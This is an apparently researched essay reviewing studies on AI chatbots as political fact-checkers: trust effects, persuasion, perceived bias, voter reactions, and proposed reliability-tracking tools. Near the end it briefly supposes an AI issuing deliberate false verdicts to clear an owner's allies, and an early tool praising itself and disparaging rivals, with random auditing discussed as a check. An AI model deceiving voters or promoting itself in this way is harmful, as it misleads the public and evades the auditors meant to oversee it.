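*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One searched left-leaning news outlets and wrote from a left-wing viewpoint, and the other did the same for the right. Both were also supposed to cite fact-checking sites where possible. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent headlines on a five-point scale, before and after questioning a chatbot about each one.

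In the first of two studies, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in it rose by 0.93 points on average, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. The chatbot's politics made little difference. Their main effect was that correctly calling a headline true raised trust less when the headline suited the other side and people saw the chatbot as politically distant from them.

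People also followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts. Trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called it false, and trust in a false one rose by 0.45 when a chatbot called it true. By these figures, a chatbot that was right about 90% of true headlines and called the rest false would raise trust in true headlines by 0.74 points on average. One that was right half the time would provide no benefit. The benefit depended on the AI's accuracy because participants were bad at noticing its mistakes.

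He and colleagues had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from participants having second thoughts or guessing what the researchers wanted. The two chatbots were usually right, labelling at least 80% of both true and false headlines correctly. Each participant checked a headline with only one of them, so nobody had to choose between two AIs that disagreed, as the minister's voters would.

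People sometimes change even strongly held beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

Follow-up experiments examined what had persuaded people. When Costello's team varied the model's instructions, most versions still reduced belief, but the one that made it argue without facts and evidence did not. In another experiment, it made little difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. So the evidence seems to have mattered more than the AI's authority. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue both for and against conspiracy theories, and, as He and colleagues note,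 it raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, which is encouraging, but someone who wanted to spread one would not give it that instruction.

Political loyalty makes some beliefs harder to change. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) describes several failed attempts to restore trust in American elections. In one, corrections convinced people that specific claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor were false, but didn't change their wider beliefs about fraud.

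Stagnaro and colleagues tried a much longer treatment. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, they gave 871 conservative Republicans a course of about 24 lessons. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned about elections and claims of fraud from both parties, and the others learned about the branches of government. Both groups could ask an AI tutor for help and had an incentive to learn the facts, but not to change their beliefs. On a 100-point scale, the lessons about elections raised confidence in American elections by 9.6 points more than the other course did. The difference was 14.7 points among people who started out distrustful, and an effect remained two weeks later.

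This is good evidence that partisans can accept facts their leaders deny. But the participants had volunteered for a paid study, and few voters would take a 24-lesson course each time an AI caught a politician lying. A single verdict might convince them that one claim was false without changing their belief in the story behind it.

### When politicians attack the AI

A politician accused by an AI can reply that it is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how well this works. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. In the strongest version of this warning,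 Democrats also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more with the AI, so they were not simply ignoring it.

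ChatGPT kept most of its influence, but the participants saw only one short message, while a politician could repeat the accusation for years. His supporters would also have more reason to resist a verdict about him than a correction about taxes.

The AI's name can matter too. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Political slant may have mattered so little to He and colleagues' participants because the chatbots in that study had no famous brand or owner. Experiments with unfamiliar chatbots may therefore overstate how readily people would accept a verdict from a system that politicians had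 spent years attacking.

People may also never ask the AI that would contradict them. In He and colleagues' second study, 293 people could choose which chatbot to use. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

Corrections can still influence people who distrust their source. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels from fact-checkers reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by roughly 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reduction was still more than 16%.

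Glauser also reports that people can regard a jury of ordinary citizens as at least as trustworthy as expert fact-checkers. The jury has to be large enough, its members have to discuss the case, and political groups have to be equally represented. Such a jury could examine the evidence behind an AI's accusation, giving sceptical voters a reason to accept the accusation even if they didn't trust the AI.

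X's Community Notes works on a similar principle, but AI may be drawing users away from it. Indicator describes a study which found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from earlier trends, though Grok may not be the only cause. If Grok is replacing the notes, users are moving from a system that requires some agreement across political lines to one that the parties view differently.

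### Whether voters punish a politician for lying

Voters who accept that a politician said something false may still support him. In 2016 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people Donald Trump's claims about rising crime, with or without a correction based on FBI statistics. The correction made beliefs about crime more accurate, including among Trump's supporters, but hardly changed how they felt about him. Before the French presidential election of 2017, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed voters misleading claims about immigration by Marine Le Pen. Her claims increased support for her. Correcting them with official figures improved voters' knowledge but did not undo that increase.

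Voters may have good reasons for this. Someone who wants less immigration doesn't have to abandon Le Pen because one of her figures was wrong, especially if he thinks her opponents also exaggerate. A single exposed falsehood gives him little new information about which candidate would govern better.

An AI that showed voters a politician's whole record might hurt the politician's reputation more than one that corrected individual claims, though one study gives little reason to expect a large effect. In 2020 Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues gave Americans fact-checks of both true and false statements by politicians. When the two kinds were equally common, participants came to doubt the false statements but felt no worse about the politician. When false statements were much more common, participants' opinion of the politician fell, but only very slightly.

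AI can change some people's preferences between candidates by means other than exposing lies. Hause Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that talking to an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That AI made a general case for her, and participants could respond to her policies without deciding that anybody had lied.

Voters do sometimes punish wrongdoing. In Brazil, the federal government audited randomly chosen towns for corruption and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2008 that mayors with several violations were less likely to win re-election if the audit came out before the vote, particularly where a local radio station could report it. Stealing public money may anger voters more than a false statistic does. The audits also described what mayors had done, while the fact-checking experiments mostly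 told people that a claim was false, without proving that the politician knew it was. Clear proof of a lie might hurt a politician more than those experiments suggest.

A politician can also suffer if a court or parliament accepts the evidence, even if his supporters never change their minds. In 2023 a committee of British MPs concluded that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled parliament about parties held during the pandemic. He resigned as an MP after seeing its findings, days before it published them. Fox likewise paid to settle Dominion's lawsuit, whatever its viewers believed. An AI could help by finding documents for a court or parliament to examine, but the politician might be safe if his own party controlled that body.

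### Tools that could make honesty pay

Forethought proposes giving people better records of who has been reliable. Its reliability tracker would collect a public figure's dated statements and score a sample of each kind, comparing factual claims with primary sources, predictions with later events, and promises with what the person did. Readers could see a separate rating for each kind of statement, examine how the tool reached it, and change the method.

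The tracker would need to check many statements to be fair. Suppose one minister's factual claims are right 90% of the time and another's 85%. If the tracker checked 100 claims from each, the less accurate minister would score the same or better about one time in six. With 2,000 claims each, this would almost never happen. Forethought estimates that checking one person's record could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which would be affordable if many readers used the result.

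Politicians could protect their ratings by making only dull claims or by deleting old ones. Forethought suggests also tracking who says interesting things and who deletes statements. It would score a vague claim by averaging the scores of several plausible interpretations. The tracker would still mostly measure falsehoods rather than lies, so a minister who often trusted bad briefings could get a worse rating than one who lied rarely but about important things.

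Another proposal would extend something like Community Notes to the whole internet. AI would write short notes about misleading passages and predict which ones readers across the political spectrum would find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought estimates a cost of one to ten cents for a tweet-length post. A provenance tool would trace each claim through its citations to the original data or witness and flag circular citations. Readers could then see, for example, that ten reports of a minister's meeting with a donor all came from the same anonymous official.

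These tools would make it easier to find out who had been honest, but they would discourage lying only if people used them and cared about the results. Forethought recognises that unreliable people would have a reason to attack the tracker and perhaps to build rival trackers that rated them better.

In a later article, Forethought argues that building such tools will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones. At present, a good tool for tracking misinformation requires editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do most of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which dishonest organisations can buy as easily as honest ones.

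The first popular tool could also be hard to replace, because people trust and adopt tools that many others use. An early tool could reinforce this by praising itself and criticising its rivals. Forethought calls the result trust lock-in, and recommends open tools whose workings outsiders can inspect. It suggests that organisations without the money to build tools could publish evaluations of existing ones. The evaluators would need public trust too, but flip tests and scores on past forecasts are easier for ordinary readers to understand than an AI's internal workings.

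### When trust becomes deference

An AI that deserved trust could make people less careful. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople's trust in experts is always blind, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman disagrees, since a novice can have good reasons to think an expert is reliable without being able to follow the expert's reasoning. But those reasons can go out of date. If an AI's owner changed it after years of good verdicts, people who relied on its old record would be judging the new version by the earlier version's verdicts.

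Few people would notice a good AI's mistakes, because checking its answers is usually a waste of time. If it is right 99% of the time and each check takes ten minutes, a user who checked every answer would need nearly 17 hours on average to find one mistake. Most people would sensibly stop checking. Forethought warns that people who depend on AI tools may gradually lose the ability to reason critically, which would make them worse at checking when it mattered.

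People already follow poor systems more than they should. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, for example, people who paid for a lie detector's verdicts followed them too often. People would presumably scrutinize a system even less if it were nearly always right.

However, not everyone has to check the AI's verdicts. Suppose independent auditors examined a random 1% of them and always recognised a false one. If the owner made the AI issue 300 false verdicts to protect his allies, the auditors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if he made it issue only one, to clear a minister the day before an election, they would have a 99% chance of missing it. Auditors would therefore have to examine all of the most consequential verdicts, and do so before people voted.
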